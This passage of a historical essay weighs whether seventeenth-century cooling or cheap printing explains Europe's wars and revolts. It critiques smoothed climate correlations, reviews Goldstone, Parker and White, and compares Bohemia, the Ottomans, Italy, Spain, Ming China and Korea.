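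If someone also simulated wars with coin tosses and smoothed the results, the wars would have phases too, and series with only a few phases often line up by chance. With three phases, as in the table, wars have a 1 in 3 chance of peaking in the middle one even if weather and war are unrelated.

As a rough rule, a series smoothed over 40 years contains one independent observation for every 20 years, so the study's 301 years of data contain only about 15. With that few, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.11 if all 301 observations were independent. The team reports all 120 correlations between its series as significant. Under the stricter threshold, the correlation between European temperature and the number of wars (−0.60) would still be significant, but those between temperature and war deaths (−0.47) and between grain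 yields and the number of wars (−0.28) would not. The data therefore still support a connection between cold and the number of wars, but far more weakly than the published significance levels suggest.

Tol and Wagner (2010), in *Climate change and violent conflict in Europe over the last millennium*, found the same problem when they smoothed their own data. They compared wars with European temperatures from 1500 to 1900 and used a thousand artificial temperature series to see how strong a correlation chance could produce. Without smoothing, the correlation was −0.14, which was significant because it was beyond the threshold of −0.11. With 20-year smoothing, the correlation nearly doubled to −0.27 but was no longer significant, because the threshold had moved to −0.36.

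The dates of the phases also depend on the filter and threshold. In the companion paper *Climate change and large-scale human population collapses in the pre-industrial era*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues smoothed hemisphere temperatures over 100 years and called a period cold if it fell below −0.42 °C on the same scale as the table. The main cold phase then ran from 1554 to 1741. By that dating, the first eighty years of the second "mild" phase were cold, although wars became rarer during that phase.

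### Did Europe have a Little Ice Age?

Two Dublin economic historians, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, took the argument about smoothing much further in *Change points and temporal dependence in reconstructions of annual temperature* (2014). They searched unsmoothed reconstructions for sudden shifts in average temperature and for a tendency for cold years to follow cold years, both of which they thought an ice age should produce. They found little evidence of either before the twentieth century. Apart from occasional decades with markedly cold summers, European weather from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth looked like random draws around a constant average.

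They suspected that the Little Ice Age was partly a product of smoothing, through what economists call the Slutsky effect. *Is Europe's Little Ice Age a myth?* (2015), a version for general readers from the World Economic Forum, illustrates this with summer temperatures in the Low Countries from 1301. A 25-year moving average shows temperatures declining from the mid-fifteenth century to the early nineteenth, with sharp cold spells, but the decline is hard to see in the annual figures.

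Kelly and Ó Gráda had made this case in an earlier article. The historian Sam White replied to it, as did the tree-ring researcher Ulf Büntgen with Lena Hellmann, and both replies defended the view that Europe had gone through sustained falls in temperature. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2014) answered that neither reply had dealt properly with their evidence, especially with the false peaks and troughs that smoothing creates.

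Glaciers advanced in these centuries, which is the obvious objection to Kelly and Ó Gráda's argument. Between 1628 and 1630, Chamonix in the Alps lost a third of its land to avalanches, snow, glaciers and floods. But a glacier adds up many years of snowfall and melting, so it acts like a moving average and can grow after a chance run of cold years. Still, Kelly and Ó Gráda acknowledge that any cooling was more likely gradual than sudden, and their tests could easily miss a gradual change in data that vary so much from year to year.

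A change too small to stand out in the annual figures could still have mattered to farmers. Suppose a harvest fails when the summer is at least two standard deviations colder than the old average, which would happen in about 2.3% of years. If the average falls by half a standard deviation, harvests fail in 6.7% of years, about three times as often. If each year's weather is independent, failures two years in a row become almost nine times as common. A second failure was especially dangerous because the first had already used up the stored grain.

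The climate explanation of the wars could also be true without an ice age. Grain failed to ripen in the cold summers around 1600, even if those summers occurred by chance. Kelly and Ó Gráda's criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that Europe's fortunes followed long warm and cold periods over centuries, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues argue.

### How much more war?

Tol and Wagner's main analysis covers almost a thousand years. At first they found about nine more conflicts under way in Europe for each degree of cooling. But wars last for years, so most conflicts in a given year continue from the year before. When they accounted for the previous two years' conflicts, the effect fell to one conflict per degree, which was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%.

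The two figures imply the same long-run effect. In the second model, an additional conflict this year leads to another 0.76 next year and 0.13 the year after that. If the temperature drops by one degree and stays there, the additional conflicts build up to 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.76 − 0.13), which is nine, as in the first model. The main difference is how much confidence the result deserves. The first estimate was about ten times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), and the second was little more than twice. The hemisphere's temperature also changed by much less than a degree. At nine conflicts per degree, the 0.10 °C change in the table comes to about one more conflict under way at any time.

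Tol and Wagner also tried seven temperature series, and only four gave a significant effect. The effect was no longer significant when they used only the years from 1300 to 1725. Most of their evidence is one long coincidence, in which Europe slowly cooled and then warmed while conflict slowly rose and then fell. They concluded that their results would support people who already believed that climate causes conflict but would give doubters no reason to change their minds.

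They also accounted for the Reformation by allowing the number of conflicts to shift in 1517. It shifted down by about 0.3 a year. This is almost no evidence about the effects of Luther's protest, for or against the popular story, because the "after 1517" period includes every year until 1980.

Iyigun and colleagues avoided the problem of the single long wave by comparing places. They divided Europe, North Africa and the Near East into squares 400 kilometres wide and recorded where 2,787 battles took place between 1400 and 1900. In an average decade, 8.8% of the squares had a battle. When a square was 0.4 °C colder, the chance of a battle there was 1.2 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 14%. The effect of cooling was about three times as large when the same place had also cooled over the previous fifty years. It was largest in farming regions and far from the coast, as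 expected if failed harvests were the cause.

The effect came mainly from medium-sized wars. The economists found this reassuring because they thought cooling was less likely to have been a key cause of the largest wars, such as the Reformation wars. So even researchers who believe that cold led to war in general don't offer it as the main explanation of the wars in the popular story.

To rule out other influences, they removed any change that the whole region shared in a given decade. If a cold decade made war likelier everywhere at once, as the idea of a General Crisis implies, their results would not show it.

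A later analysis weakens the finding. *The Intensification Effects of Climate Change on Political Instability* (Iyigun, Mueller and Qian, 2023) uses similar data, but its margins of error allow for neighbouring places resembling each other, the problem that made Rome look like a cause of Protestantism. In this analysis, a single fifty-year period of strong cooling had no effect on conflict. Two in a row raised the chance of fighting by 3.9 percentage points, but with a standard error of 2.0, which just misses the usual 5% standard for significance. In the squares with their own temperature proxies, the increase was 15 points and clearly significant. Perhaps the effect is stronger there because the data are better, but those squares provide only about a fifth of the observations and may be unusual in other ways.

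*A song of neither ice nor fire* (2021), however, concludes that temperature extremes had no effect on violent conflict in Europe across the second millennium. It calls the field's mixed results counter-intuitive because weather so clearly affects farming. They may be less puzzling if each step from weather to war does not always lead to the next. A cold summer usually reduced the harvest, but hungry people could buy grain from elsewhere, move away or starve without fighting.

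### Standards for linking climate to history

In 2021 the historian Dagomar Degroot and colleagues from several disciplines proposed standards for this kind of research in the *Nature* article *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*. They wrote that researchers often overlook how much past climates varied from place to place and how hard historical sources are to interpret. They wanted studies to trace the mechanism by which climate affected a society and to acknowledge the uncertainty at each scale of time and place.

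Zhang and colleagues set out a mechanism, but they test it on averages for a whole continent. They defend this choice by arguing that local politics can't explain why countries with such different institutions had crises at the same time. This is a reasonable challenge to historians who explain each war separately. But the wars of the period were connected. Spain's war with the Dutch, for example, helped draw Spain into the war in Germany. Crises can therefore happen at the same time because they spread from one country to another, even without a shared cause like the weather.

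Degroot and colleagues also thought that the field paid too much attention to disasters, and they described several ways in which societies survived cold periods or even did well in them. In Norway, for example, fisheries suffered badly when the sea cooled in the seventeenth century, and by the early eighteenth century people had abandoned many coastal villages. They turned to logging, timber exports and shipbuilding, and Norway ended up with a large merchant fleet.

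## Histories of harvest failure, taxation and revolt

In the 1640s the Ming dynasty fell in China, Catalonia and Portugal rebelled against the king of Spain, Ukraine rose against Poland, and Charles I fought his own subjects in Scotland, Ireland and England. Historians have argued since the 1950s about why so many governments broke down at about the same time. Most have looked for the cause in taxes, food and population rather than in print. Their histories follow decisions inside particular states that don't show up in continent-wide averages.

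### Expensive courts

Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, opened the debate in 1954 by asking why the economic growth of the sixteenth century had not led straight into the Industrial Revolution. He answered that merchants and manufacturers had expanded inside a feudal society that they were not yet strong enough to break up, and that left most people too poor to buy their goods. The economic historian Jan de Vries (2009), in *The Economic Crisis of the Seventeenth Century after Fifty Years*, rejects the Marxism but still finds Hobsbawm's questions about demand useful. The theory explains little about the revolts, though. Hugh Trevor-Roper (1959), in *The General Crisis of the 17th Century*, complained that Hobsbawm never said what connected the economy with the English Revolution. Hobsbawm replied that politics had not been his main subject.

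Trevor-Roper himself blamed the cost of government. During the sixteenth century, princes took on thousands of officials they could not afford to pay properly. Officials drew small salaries and made the rest of their living from fees, gifts and favourable bargains. England's Lord Treasurer had a salary of £365 a year, but in 1635 Archbishop Laud reckoned that the post offered more than £7,000 in honest profits. Kings also sold offices to raise cash, and the buyers recovered the price from the public. Trevor-Roper estimated that the crown's subjects bore at least three-quarters of the cost of the royal bureaucracy in this way. They could bear this while the economy was growing, but trade slumped around 1620 and war taxes rose.

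He didn't think war was a sufficient explanation. Kings had fought through much of the sixteenth century without setting off revolutions like these. England had the greatest revolution although it was neutral in the European war, and Germany, which suffered most from the fighting, had none.

Other historians replied to Trevor-Roper in Mousnier, Elliott and colleagues (1960), *Discussion of H. R. Trevor-Roper*. One thought that war had drained royal treasuries much more than courts had, and asked for figures. He was probably right, since most governments then spent far more on armies, navies and old war debts than on their courts. E. H. Kossmann pointed out that the Fronde, the French revolt of 1648–53, was partly a conflict between two groups of royal officials. He also noted that the southern Netherlands kept its court, yet its crisis was no worse than that of the Dutch Republic, which had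 got rid of its court.

Kossmann doubted that there had been a general crisis, and wrote that in the Dutch Republic "nothing very much happened". Geoffrey Parker's *Crisis and Catastrophe* (2008) nonetheless includes a Dutch change of regime in its list of 49 major revolts and revolutions between 1635 and 1666. The list also counts the return of Charles II twice, once for Britain and Ireland and once for the American colonies, so its length is poor evidence of a single crisis. The Danish historian Niels Steensgaard, whom de Vries quotes, complained that "crisis" had come to mean what historians of other centuries call history.

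### Too many people, too few posts

The sociologist Jack Goldstone offered a more precise theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). It starts with population growing faster than farm output. Food prices then rise, real wages fall, and young people without land crowd into the towns. The government gets poorer too, because armies cost more and many of its taxes and rents are fixed sums that buy less each year. It borrows, sells land, or invents taxes that the rich consider illegal.

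Meanwhile, more sons of the elite survive to adulthood and newly rich families want to join them, but the number of good posts hardly changes. If 110 men compete for 100 posts, ten go without a post. If the number of candidates then grows by 20%, to 132, the number who go without more than triples, to 32. Such men have the education and connections to lead a revolt.

Goldstone multiplied the three pressures together to get an index of political stress:

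stress = popular hardship × competition within the elite × the state's financial distress

The index doubles if one of its three factors doubles, and rises eightfold if all three do. Hungry people may riot, but a solvent government with a united elite can usually put the riots down. The theory explains why revolts clustered in the first half of the seventeenth century, after a long rise in population, and became rarer when that growth stopped. Goldstone thought ideas had their greatest influence after a government collapsed, when people were deciding what should replace it. That fits England, where the pamphlet boom followed the breakdown.

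The multiplication is an assumption, however, and Goldstone chose his measures knowing when the revolutions had happened. It is also unclear what caused the population to grow or shrink. De Vries thinks that disease, which varied independently of the food supply, mattered more than any shortage of food. Life expectancy in England was above 38 years in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, higher than it would be again until well into the nineteenth. This counts against the view that the English were outgrowing their food supply, but less against Goldstone's theory, because people can get poorer and angrier without starving.

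### Bad weather and bad government

In *Global Crisis* (2013), Parker added weather to the explanation, arguing that cold and drought struck societies that were already overcrowded, at war and heavily taxed. Some places had very little margin for a bad harvest. Around 1620, Jiangnan, the lower Yangzi region, had about 20 million people, or almost 1,200 per square mile. Governments kept fighting despite these conditions, and between 1618 and 1678 Spain was at peace for only three years and France for eleven. Armies spread disease, ate villagers' food and brought more taxes, so a war could turn a poor harvest into a famine.

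Parker thinks rulers' choices decided who suffered most. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz quotes Parker's remark that it took "human stupidity" to turn the climate crisis into a catastrophe. This makes the theory more believable than one in which cold leads directly to revolt, but it also makes the weather's contribution harder to measure. The size of the cooling is also uncertain. David Parrott's review of Parker's book in the London Review of Books mentions global cooling of 2 °C, while Zhang and colleagues' averages for the Northern Hemisphere differ by only 0.10 °C between the mild and cold phases. Some regions may well have been 2 °C colder in some years, but Parrott's figure is for the whole globe.

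### From drought to rebellion in Anatolia

The Celali rebellions wrecked much of Ottoman Anatolia between 1596 and 1610. Nobody was printing books in Ottoman Turkish at the time, so cheap print could not have caused them. Sam White's *The climate of rebellion in the early modern Ottoman Empire* (2011) gives the fullest account of the role of climate. White is one of the historians who defended the idea of a Little Ice Age against Kelly and Ó Gráda.

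White's account begins with how the government fed Istanbul and the army. It ordered provinces to deliver sheep, grain and other goods, often at below-market prices. This worked while the provinces had plenty to spare. But the population grew quickly during the sixteenth century, and peasants ploughed drier land where the harvest often failed. White gives a chapter to one such area, the province of Karaman and its district of Larende.

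In the early 1590s Anatolia suffered its longest drought in about six centuries and some very cold winters. Crops failed, pastures dried up, and disease killed many of the weakened sheep and cattle. In 1593 the sultan went to war with the Habsburgs in Hungary. His army needed meat, but animals were also dying in the Balkans, where the government usually got much of its meat. Officials therefore demanded more sheep from Anatolia, including Karaman.

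Such an order could ruin a district, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the district's herders keep 1,000 sheep and raise 300 lambs a year. They need 200 lambs to replace old animals, so they can deliver 100 sheep to the government. If drought and disease kill half the flock, the survivors raise 150 lambs and the herders need 100 as replacements, which leaves 50 to spare. An order for the usual 100 sheep now takes 50 from the breeding flock and makes the next year's surplus smaller still, and in the 1590s the government was asking for more than usual.

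Some villagers and herders resisted or turned to banditry, and by 1596 Larende was in revolt. The rebels then gained trained men from the war. The government had hired young villagers as musketeers and dismissed them when it no longer needed them, but many kept their guns. After the battle of Mezőkeresztes in October 1596, it also revoked the land grants of cavalrymen who had missed the muster, and some of them joined the rebels. Rebel armies drove peasants from their farms, which reduced the harvest and the number of taxpayers, so the government demanded more from the remaining villages. White attributes millions of deaths to the rebellion and what followed, and considers it a turning point after more than a century of Ottoman expansion.

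The sociologist Karen Barkey put less weight on hunger. In *Bandits and Bureaucrats* (1994), she described the Celali leaders as former soldiers who wanted government posts, and the government did appease some of them by making them governors. The two accounts are compatible, since Barkey explains what the leaders wanted and White explains why so many people were desperate enough to follow them and why the revolt began when and where it did. The empire had also fought Persia from 1578 to 1590 without a rebellion on this scale, so war alone is not a good explanation. No one can test whether the revolt would have happened without the drought, but in White's account the drought left the provinces unable to meet demands that they had met before.

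### The fall of the Ming

A similar sequence brought down the Ming dynasty. From 1618 it was at war with the Manchus in the north-east and repeatedly raised the land tax to pay for its armies. Between 1626 and 1640 China had extreme droughts followed by great floods, as well as locusts and smallpox, according to the historian Frederic Wakeman, whom de Vries quotes. Parker counts fewer than ten major armed uprisings in the 1610s, over seventy in the 1620s and over eighty in the 1630s.

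In 1629, to save money, the Ming government cut back the relay stations that carried official messages and dismissed many of the couriers in a region where crops were failing. Li Zicheng, who had worked at a station, became the leader of a rebel army. He took Beijing in 1644, and the emperor killed himself. A Ming general then let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight Li, and they founded the Qing dynasty. According to Parker's *The World Crisis*, the civil war that followed lasted forty years.

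The official figures for cultivated land fell from 191 million acres in 1602 to 67 million in 1645. Some of this fall must reflect the collapse of record-keeping under rival governments, but local records suggest terrible losses. Wakeman's explanation included, besides weather and war, a slump in world trade that he thought had reduced the supply of silver, on which the Chinese economy depended. If so, China and Spain were connected by trade as well as by climate.

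### The Dutch and the Japanese

The Dutch Republic had its golden age in the same cold century. Winters near Haarlem in the middle of the seventeenth century were about half a degree colder on average than in the same decades of the next three centuries, and the Republic was at peace for only fourteen of the sixty years after 1618. Yet revenue from Dutch customs duties rose by 60% between 1590 and the early 1620s, and by another 60% by 1650, to about two and a half times the original amount.

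In an essay for Historical Climatology, Dagomar Degroot begins his explanation with the unusual Dutch economy. In most countries nearly everyone grew crops for local markets, so a bad summer left them with neither food nor income. The Dutch imported much of their grain from the Baltic, and their merchants could store it and sell it wherever prices were highest. De Vries reports that Dutch ships first entered the Mediterranean in the 1590s, carrying Baltic grain to relieve famine, and that their number rose from about 19 a year in that decade to 98 a year by the 1640s. Degroot also argues that some changes in the weather helped the Dutch, such as easterly winds that favoured their fleets in battles against England.

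The historian Anne McCants (2020), in a commentary for MIT on the Dutch golden age, gives more credit to Dutch society. It paid for orphanages and almshouses, and let immigrants, labourers' sons and, more than elsewhere, women try to get rich. Both probably helped people through hard years, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the ships. Part of the Dutch success depended on other people's failed harvests, so not every country could have copied it.

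Japan is Parker's main example of good government. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, stayed out of foreign wars. America's *Storm Warning*, a review of Parker's book, adds that they built granaries and so had food in reserve when harvests failed. But Parker's own figures show some forty revolts and two hundred smaller rural uprisings between 1590 and 1642, more than in any similar period for two centuries. About 25,000 people took part in the largest, at Shimabara in 1637–38. The shogunate survived it, and the long peace came afterwards. Japan is therefore good evidence that a state can survive cold weather, but weaker evidence that wise rulers can prevent revolt.

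### Crisis or coincidence?

De Vries accepts that much of Europe had a serious economic setback in the early seventeenth century, but he finds "a great deal of suggestive correlation" between climate and crisis and much less convincing evidence of causation. Farmers could plant hardier grain or keep more animals, and trade moved food around, so the effect of a colder climate soon becomes hard to distinguish from the other influences on a market. He thinks cold may have killed more people directly than through the food supply, though the evidence for this is also only suggestive. Paul Warde (2015) raised the same doubt in the title of an essay, *Global crisis or global coincidence?* Michael Marmé (2008) questioned whether comparing China with Europe helps at all in *Locating Linkages or Painting Bull's-Eyes around Bullet Holes?*, whose title alludes to a man who fires at a barn and then paints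 a target around the holes.

When historians choose a period after seeing when the revolts happened, chance alone can make it look unusually full of revolts. Suppose twenty countries each have one great revolt in a century, at a random date. A thirty-year period chosen in advance would contain six revolts on average, but the busiest thirty years would usually contain nine or more.

Chance can't explain everything, though. Parker cites counts of popular revolts in Aquitaine, in south-western France, which averaged about one a year from 1590 to 1634, about eleven a year from 1635 to 1660, and fewer than three a year from then until 1715. The timing suggests that taxes, rather than temperature, caused the increase. France was at war with Spain from 1635 to 1659, and the government raised taxes steeply to pay for the fighting.

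The later years of Louis XIV's reign are the hardest for the climate explanation to account for. Parrott points out that the winter of 1695 was the worst in five hundred years, and that January 1709 was colder still. Louis was also fighting enormous wars and taxing his subjects to pay for them. More than a million people in France died of hunger, cold and disease between 1691 and 1701, and another 600,000 in the winter of 1708–09. Yet there was no new Fronde, so even cold, war and heavy taxes together were not sufficient for a general revolt. Parker suggests that welfare, better farming and control of epidemics had made disorder less likely. Parrott doubts that these did much in France, and is more persuaded by Parker's suggestion that the earlier crisis had killed so many people that there was more food for the rest. Another possibility is that revolt was less likely because Louis had given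 the nobility and the law courts good reasons to support him. In Goldstone's model, if one of the three factors is low, the index stays low even when the others are high.

Blaming the climate therefore has much the same weakness as blaming the printing press. Cold weather, like the press, was present in the countries that broke down and also in some that prospered, and it continued after the upheavals ended. *The General Crisis of the Seventeenth Century Revisited*, the introduction to a 2008 forum in the *American Historical Review*, describes Parker as treating climate change as the necessary condition of the crisis. That is hard to defend for France, where war taxes alone could perhaps have produced the revolts. Parker's book is more convincing when it compares states that collapsed with states that didn't, because a coincidence in dates cannot explain why Japan fared better than China.

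White answers the charge best, because specific evidence could disprove his explanation. It would fail if Larende had rebelled before the government demanded its sheep, or if its flocks had been healthy. Pettegree's history of printing in Wittenberg follows particular printers, orders and books, so it is convincing for the same reason. A general claim that cold or cheap print made society unstable is much harder to check.

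Careful accounts also tend to lose their qualifications when they reach the public. In E-International Relations' *Review*, Degroot called Parker's book a coming of age for climate history. But when Parker drew lessons from the Little Ice Age for the *New York Times*, Degroot (2014) objected that the conclusion had become too simple because it treated the cold as a disaster for everyone who lived through it.

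## Comparisons across places and periods

Comparing countries is one of the few ways to test a general claim about the effects of print or cold weather. If a country without presses had a religious war, print was not necessary for such a war. Busy presses in a country that had no Reformation would show that print was not sufficient to cause one.

### A religious war before the press

Bohemia had its own reformation and fifteen years of religious war before Gutenberg printed anything. The movement began at the Bethlehem Chapel in Prague, where Jan Hus preached in Czech against the wealth and corruption of the clergy between 1402 and 1412. Hübner (2024) reports in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that Hus preached at least three times a day.

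The campaign used pictures and parades as well as sermons. In *Art and Propaganda in Hussite Bohemia*, Fudge (1993) describes pairs of contrasting pictures on the chapel walls. In one pair, Christ carried his cross while the pope rode a horse. In another, Christ washed his disciples' feet while monks kissed the pope's. The contrasts were simple enough that protesters could carry similar pictures through the streets. In 1412, during a quarrel over indulgences, Hus's supporters paraded a man dressed as a prostitute, who offered fake indulgences to a cheering crowd.

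People who couldn't read could also learn songs. After the Hussites defeated an invading army, a priest wrote one in 1421 for children to sing around Prague, thanking God for driving out the foreigners. Readers had handwritten manifestos, some in several languages, which Hübner considers the movement's most important medium from 1412. University masters also taught laypeople to argue about theology, according to Reading Religion's notice of *Preachers, Partisans, and Rebellious Religion*, a book by the historian Marcela Perett.

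In 1415 a church council at Constance condemned Hus, and he died at the stake. Bohemian nobles protested and put Hussite preachers into the parish churches they controlled. In July 1419 a Hussite crowd threw several Prague councillors out of a window, and King Wenceslas died a few weeks later. Many Bohemians refused to accept his brother and heir, Sigismund, who had promised Hus safe passage to Constance. In 1420 the pope declared a crusade against them. Hussite armies defeated one crusade after another. The war ended in 1434, when moderate Hussites joined the Catholics and beat the radicals. The moderates kept their central practice of giving laypeople wine as well as bread at communion.

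Most Bohemians remained Hussite until the Thirty Years' War. Becker and colleagues write that the emperor and the pope violently suppressed the movement before it could spread further, but they are wrong about the suppression.

Becker and colleagues are right that the Hussite movement won few followers outside Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia, whereas Luther's ideas crossed Europe within a few years. The lack of print could explain the difference, but so could language and nationality. The Hussites mostly preached in Czech and drove many German Catholics out of Bohemian towns, which probably made it harder to win over Germans. The comparison therefore shows that a reformation and a long religious war could happen without print, but not whether a movement as wide as Luther's needed it. The Hussite wars are like the fire started by an overturned stove in Mackie's house-fire example, because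 a different set of conditions produced a similar result.

### Revolt and the missing Turkish press

The Ottoman Empire also had upheavals without cheap print. No one printed a book in Turkish in the empire until 1729. In 1511 a preacher known as Şahkulu led a revolt in Anatolia in support of the shah of Persia, whose agents had spread his religious claims there partly through Turkish poems. The Celali rebellions followed at the end of the century, and soldiers in Istanbul helped overthrow sultans in 1622 and 1648.

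The usual explanation is that sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515, on pain of death, but nobody has found the decrees. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, note that a scholar who mentioned such a decree in 1911 could not have seen it in the Ottoman archives, which hold no edicts from before 1553. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers took up in the nineteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues still think there was some severe restriction, because the sultan's later permission to print reads as though it lifted one. Istanbul already had people with the skill to print, since Jewish printers worked there from 1493 and Armenians from the 1560s, both in their own alphabets.

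Coşgel and colleagues explain the restriction by what rulers could gain or lose. Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people to obey and pay taxes. The scholars' authority came from teaching in person, and a student had to read a text aloud to his teacher before he could pass it on. Cheap books would have weakened that authority. Suppose a country produces 100 units of wealth and the sultan collects 20%. If printing raises production to 110 but his share falls to 19%, he collects 20.9 and should allow it. At 17%, he collects 18.7 and should ban it, even though the country would be richer with printing.

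Their formula also allows for partial restrictions:

ruler's revenue = *β*₀ × *S*₀ × *θ* × *e*^(*γθ*)

Here *S*₀ is what the country produces without the new technology, and *β*₀ sets the ruler's basic share. *θ* measures how freely people use the technology, starting from 1 for no use at all, and *γ* is negative if the technology weakens the ruler's authority. Revenue is highest when *θ* = −1/*γ*. If completely free use would make *θ* equal to 2, a ruler facing a *γ* of −0.4 should not interfere, because revenue keeps rising up to that point. If *γ* is −0.8, he should allow only enough use to bring *θ* to 1.25, and if it is −1 or below, he should ban the technology.

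According to Coşgel and colleagues, European kings had less to fear from print because they had depended less on the church for their authority since the late thirteenth century. They would also have lost more by suppressing it, since a printer expelled from one state could set up in the next. The Ottoman rulers' enthusiasm for guns supports part of the argument. Their infantry began using firearms within a few decades of first encountering them, so general hostility to new technology is a poor explanation for the lack of Ottoman presses.

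But nobody has measured *γ*. Coşgel and colleagues infer the threat to the sultan's authority partly from the restriction they want to explain. Weak demand could explain much of the delay instead. After the sultan allowed printing in Turkish in the 1720s, only 33 books appeared in the rest of the century. The permission covered few printers and no religious books, which surely held the trade back, but historians also put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% as late as 1800. Schwartz argues in *Book history, print, and the Middle East* that historians of the region have focused on printing because the field grew out of studies of Europe. Her criticism applies to any comparison that treats the Ottomans simply as Europeans without a press.

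### Italy and Spain

Italy had busy presses and many small states, as Germany did, but no part of it had a lasting Reformation. Protestant ideas did reach Italian readers. *The Benefit of Christ*, a short book that borrowed from Calvin, appeared in Venice in 1543, and one former bishop claimed that 40,000 copies sold there. Inquisitors destroyed so many that historians long thought none had survived. Venetian printers also printed attacks on the pope for export. Fudge describes a Czech Bible, printed in Venice in 1506, that shows the pope in the fires of hell.

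Italian rulers had little reason to break with Rome. The pope governed much of central Italy, and Spain controlled Milan and Naples. Leading families elsewhere in Italy hoped to make their sons bishops, cardinals or popes. In Saxony, by contrast, the elector Frederick the Wise refused to send Luther to Rome. Becker and colleagues point out that Frederick seems to have remained a devout Catholic with a huge collection of relics. He protected Luther partly to keep the pope from interfering in his lands. Political fragmentation helped Luther because at least one ruler wanted to protect him and was strong enough to do so.

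The Spanish crown had even less to gain, because it already chose the country's bishops and had its own Inquisition. In 1557–58 inquisitors discovered small Protestant groups in Seville and Valladolid. A smuggler had brought books from Geneva for the Seville group. A law of 1558 threatened unlicensed printers with death, and within a few years the Inquisition had destroyed both groups. The emperor had also banned Luther's books in Germany, but many of the princes and city councils who should have enforced the ban chose not to, so censorship alone doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

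Neither Italy nor Spain was peaceful. France and the Habsburgs fought over Italy until 1559, and in the 1640s Naples, Sicily, Catalonia and Portugal all rebelled against the king of Spain. These revolts broke out among Catholics, largely over taxes, food and the demands of war, so a divided church can't have caused them.

### China and Korea

Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by the ninth century at the latest. A carver pasted a handwritten page face down on a block and cut away the wood around the characters. The printer inked the block, laid paper on it and rubbed the paper with a brush. Chinese craftsmen had movable type from the 1040s, but a printer needed many thousands of pieces to cover all the characters. Blocks cost less up front, and a publisher could store them and print more copies whenever there were buyers.

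From the mid-sixteenth century, commercial publishers in Fujian, Nanjing, Suzhou and Hangzhou sold large numbers of novels, almanacs, medical handbooks and model examination essays. The Italian Jesuit Matteo Ricci, who arrived in China in the 1580s, was struck by the number of books and their low prices. Much of this trade supported the existing order. Ambitious men across the empire studied the same Confucian texts to pass the government's examinations, and publishers sold them the books they needed.

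Print spread religious dissent in China too. In 1509, eight years before Luther's theses, scriptures by a former soldier named Luo Qing appeared in print. They were written in everyday language and inspired sects that lasted for centuries. But China's provincial governors were officials whom the emperor could dismiss, not hereditary princes who could adopt a new church. When the government arrested the unorthodox writer Li Zhi in 1602 and ordered his books burned, he had no prince to protect him as Frederick of Saxony had protected Luther. He killed himself in prison. Publishers went on selling his work despite the order.

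The Ming dynasty fell in 1644, about a century after the publishing boom began. War taxes, drought and the dismissal of couriers are better-documented causes of the collapse than print, and it is hard to find a step at which cheap books were needed. An argument for blaming print could point to the timing, since almost the same interval separates Luther from the Thirty Years' War.

Korea had movable type but no large market for books. The oldest surviving book printed with metal type is Korean and dates from 1377. From 1403 royal workshops cast hundreds of thousands of pieces of type, but mostly to print small editions for officials and scholars. Even after the court introduced a simple Korean alphabet in the 1440s, most serious books were in classical Chinese, which few Koreans could read, and there were few booksellers. The dynasty survived Japanese and Manchu invasions during the cold phase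 and lasted until 1910. Korea is a good reason not to treat the invention itself as the cause of upheavals, though it is a poor test of what cheap print does.

### What the dates can show

The 67-year delay between Gutenberg and Luther is easy to explain, because book prices had to fall first and printers had to find readers beyond the church and the universities. The 168-year delay between Gutenberg and the Thirty Years' War is harder to defend. Few European countries went that long without a major war, so a theory that allows such a delay is almost impossible to refute.

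The timing of wars between Catholics and Protestants fits the growth of Protestant churches and alliances much better than it fits the spread of presses. Printing reached Italy in 1465 and France in 1470, but only France had such a war, which began 92 years later, in 1562. In Germany the gap was 96 years, from 1450 to the start of the Schmalkaldic War in 1546. In Switzerland it was only about 63 years, from Basel's first press around 1468 to the battle of Kappel in 1531.

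Cold doesn't explain the early upheavals any better. Luther's protest, the Peasants' War, the battle of Kappel and the Schmalkaldic War all came in the phase that Zhang and colleagues call mild. Some districts may have had bad harvests that don't show in a continental average, but a long cold phase was clearly not necessary for religious change, mass revolt or religious war.

### The cases side by side

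In the table, "cold" refers to Zhang and colleagues' phase of 1560–1660.

| Case | Cheap print | Cold | Political fragmentation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemia, 1419–34 | No | No | Moderate: powerful nobles, disputed throne | Religious change and long war |
| Holy Roman Empire, 1517–55 | Yes | No | High | Reformation, mass revolt, short war |
| Holy Roman Empire, 1560–1617 | Yes | Yes | High | Mostly peace |
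| Holy Roman Empire, 1618–48 | Yes | Yes | High | Long and very deadly war |
| France, 1562–98 | Yes | Yes | Moderate: one weak crown | Repeated religious civil wars |
| Italy, 1517–1660 | Yes | From 1560 | High | No lasting Reformation; foreign wars, later revolts |
| Spain, 1517–1660 | Yes | From 1560 | Low in church matters | No Reformation; revolts in the 1640s |
| Ottoman Empire, 1596–1610 | Almost none in Turkish | Yes | Low | Mass revolt; the state survived |
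| Ming China, 1560–1644 | Yes | Yes | Low | No comparable religious split; the state collapsed |
| Korea, 1560–1660 | Little | Yes | Low | Foreign invasions; the state survived |

The Empire's entries for 1560–1617 and 1618–48 differ only in the outcome, so print, cold and fragmentation can't explain why war came in 1618 and not a generation earlier. The Habsburgs' family quarrels and debts, and Ferdinand's treatment of the Protestant nobles, are better candidates because they changed in the years before the war.

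The best test of whether the Thirty Years' War could have happened without print would be a region that was cold, politically fragmented and divided by religion but had no presses. No such region existed in western or central Europe by 1560. The Hussite wars, which predate the printing press, are the nearest substitute, but they began in a different climate, and the severe winters of the 1430s came after more than ten years of fighting.

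The table also has only ten rows, and three of them describe the same empire. Some entries depend on judgement. France had a single king, for example, but in 1562 he was a child who could not control his nobles, so a historian could reasonably call the country fragmented.

Causes that work only in combination are easy to miss in a table like this. Italy had print without a Reformation, but print could still have been essential in Germany, where some princes were willing to protect Luther.

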